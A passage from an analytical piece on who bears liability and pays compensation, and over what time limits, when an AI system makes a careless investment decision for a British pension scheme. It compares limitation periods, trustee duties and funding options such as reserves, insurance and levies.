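- For negligence, a claimant has six years from the damage, or three years from when they could reasonably have discovered it if that is later. A long-stop bars the claim 15 years after the careless act, even if nobody could have discovered the harm sooner.
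- For breach of trust, a beneficiary usually has six years. If the beneficiary has only a future interest in the trust's property, time starts when that becomes a present interest.

The last rule may help a member who sues after retiring, though lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a pension pot. There is also no time limit for claims over fraud by a trustee or for recovering trust property that a trustee still holds, and deliberate concealment can postpone the time limit for other claims. In a 2018 case about Lloyds Bank's pension schemes, the High Court held that the Act did not bar members' claims for underpaid pensions, although a scheme's own rules might bar claims for arrears more than six years old. Members are therefore better protected if a scheme underpays their pensions than if it invests badly.

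The table assumes that a new system enters service and makes a careless investment decision in late December 2026. It includes the EU periods for comparison, assuming that the relevant law applies.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | The EU's minimum period for keeping logs ends |
| 2032 | The six-year minimum for many British scheme records ends, and an ordinary contract claim against the supplier expires |
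| 2036 | The EU period for technical documents ends, as does the normal right to claim under the Product Liability Directive |
| 2038 | A contract claim expires if the parties signed a deed |
| 2041 | The British long-stop bars negligence claims |
| 2051 | The EU's 25-year limit for slow-appearing injuries ends |
| 2062 | Trustees with a good comparison fund could first expect a one-point error in returns to reach two standard errors |
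| 2066 | The worker's first pension payment is due |
| 2072 | A breach of trust claim expires, if time started at retirement |

A negligence claim against the supplier expires 21 years before the trustees would have reasonable statistical evidence of the error. They can improve their position by signing the contract as a deed and asking for an indemnity, a promise to cover specified losses. The time limit for claiming under an indemnity often starts only when the loss occurs, but neither a deed nor an indemnity helps if the supplier has no money by then.

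### Who answers when everyone has gone

Britain's Pensions Regulator holds trustees and scheme managers accountable for outcomes whether or not AI supported the decision, according to *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026), the announcement of its May plan. The October guidance, whose principles Tapper reproduces, explains how existing duties apply to AI and doesn't create separate rules. Under the guidance, trustees should keep AI risks under review throughout a system's life and plan for AI becoming unavailable. A working group convened by the regulator added a practical guide in November, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

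This gives trustees a good reason to be careful in 2026, but it does much less for the worker in 2066. The Pensions Regulator expects continuing tests and monitoring, but neither its plan nor the seven principles set a period for keeping the results. By 2066, most of the trustees who approved the decision will have died or left decades earlier. If the trustee was a company, it may have owned almost nothing apart from the fund it held for members.

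Trustees who delegated investment to a fund manager may also have a defence. The Pensions Act 1995 stops schemes from excluding trustees' liability for carelessness in investing, but it protects trustees who took reasonable steps to check that the manager was competent and had suitable experience. Trustees who are accountable for a delegated decision may therefore have to show that they supervised it properly, but not have to make good the loss.

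The supplier may be no easier to pursue for compensation, and the model itself cannot owe anyone money. A supplier with a 3% chance of closing in any year has only a 30% chance of lasting until 2066.

DWP could repay people underpaid since the 1980s because it still existed, still had many of the files and could draw on public money. A pension scheme likewise needs an institution, records and a source of money that last longer than its trustees. Any scheme that takes over the members should have to take over their records and the duty to investigate old decisions. If a scheme closes with no successor, a public archive should receive the files. New trustees should answer for maintaining the records and pursuing valid claims, but it would be unfair to make them pay personally for a decision made before they were born.

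### Paying for redress

Somebody still has to provide the money. In a defined contribution scheme, any money taken from the fund would come out of other members' pots, and those members may have suffered the same loss.

| Source | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Members, or the supplier through a deposit | The money exists before the claim | It is too small if everyone loses at once |
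| Insurance | Members or the supplier, through premiums | It spreads the cost of isolated mistakes | Cover can end long before the harm appears |
| Industry levy | Other schemes and firms, and so their members | It survives the failure of one supplier | Careful schemes pay for careless ones |
| State guarantee | Taxpayers at the time | It can cover losses across the whole industry | It encourages risk-taking and moves the cost to a later generation |

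Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a blameworthy error that costs a member £59,000 by 2066. A reserve that covers the expected loss of £5,900 would require setting aside about £98 a year for forty years, at a return of 2% after inflation, or 3.3% of the worker's £3,000 contribution. But the error would affect every scheme member of the same age, so if it happened, the reserve would cover only a tenth of each loss.

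If twenty equal-sized schemes pooled their reserves, the pool could cover full compensation for two of them. If their models made independent mistakes, there would be a 96% chance that the pool could pay at least half of all claims. If they all used the same model, there would be a 10% chance that all twenty would claim together, and each would get a tenth of the compensation it needed. Regulators would need to know which schemes share a model before they could set a fair levy.

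Insurance has a similar problem, and cover may also end before the harm is found. Professional indemnity policies, which firms buy to cover their mistakes, normally pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. A supplier that closes may buy several more years of cover, but rarely forty. Insurance works better for errors that are found quickly, such as a wrong charge or a payment to the wrong person.

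Britain has two levy-funded schemes for pensions, but neither would cover this loss. The Pension Protection Fund compensates members of defined benefit schemes when their employer becomes insolvent and the scheme cannot pay enough. The Fraud Compensation Fund covers some losses from dishonesty. After a court ruling in 2020 opened it to victims of certain pension scams, the expected claims far exceeded its money, and parliament passed a law in 2021 so that the government could lend it more. The fund has to repay the loan from later levies, so schemes with no part in the fraud bear the cost.

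State guarantees also make people who had no part in the error pay for it. HMRC's *Great Britain National Insurance Fund Account* (2026) explains that contributions from workers and employers fund the state pension. The money for the arrears that DWP paid in the 2020s therefore came largely from people working then, some of whom were not born when the errors began.

The sources work best in combination. A deposit from the supplier could pay for investigations and small errors, insurance could cover isolated mistakes, and a levy could cover claims against a supplier that has closed. The state would step in only for losses across many schemes, and only up to a minimum income. All of these sources should pay only for decisions that were careless given the evidence available in 2026. Compensating members for every disappointing return would in effect guarantee investment results without having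 charged for the guarantee. An independent panel should decide which decisions were careless, since the trustees of 2066 will want to protect the fund and members will want the largest possible payment.
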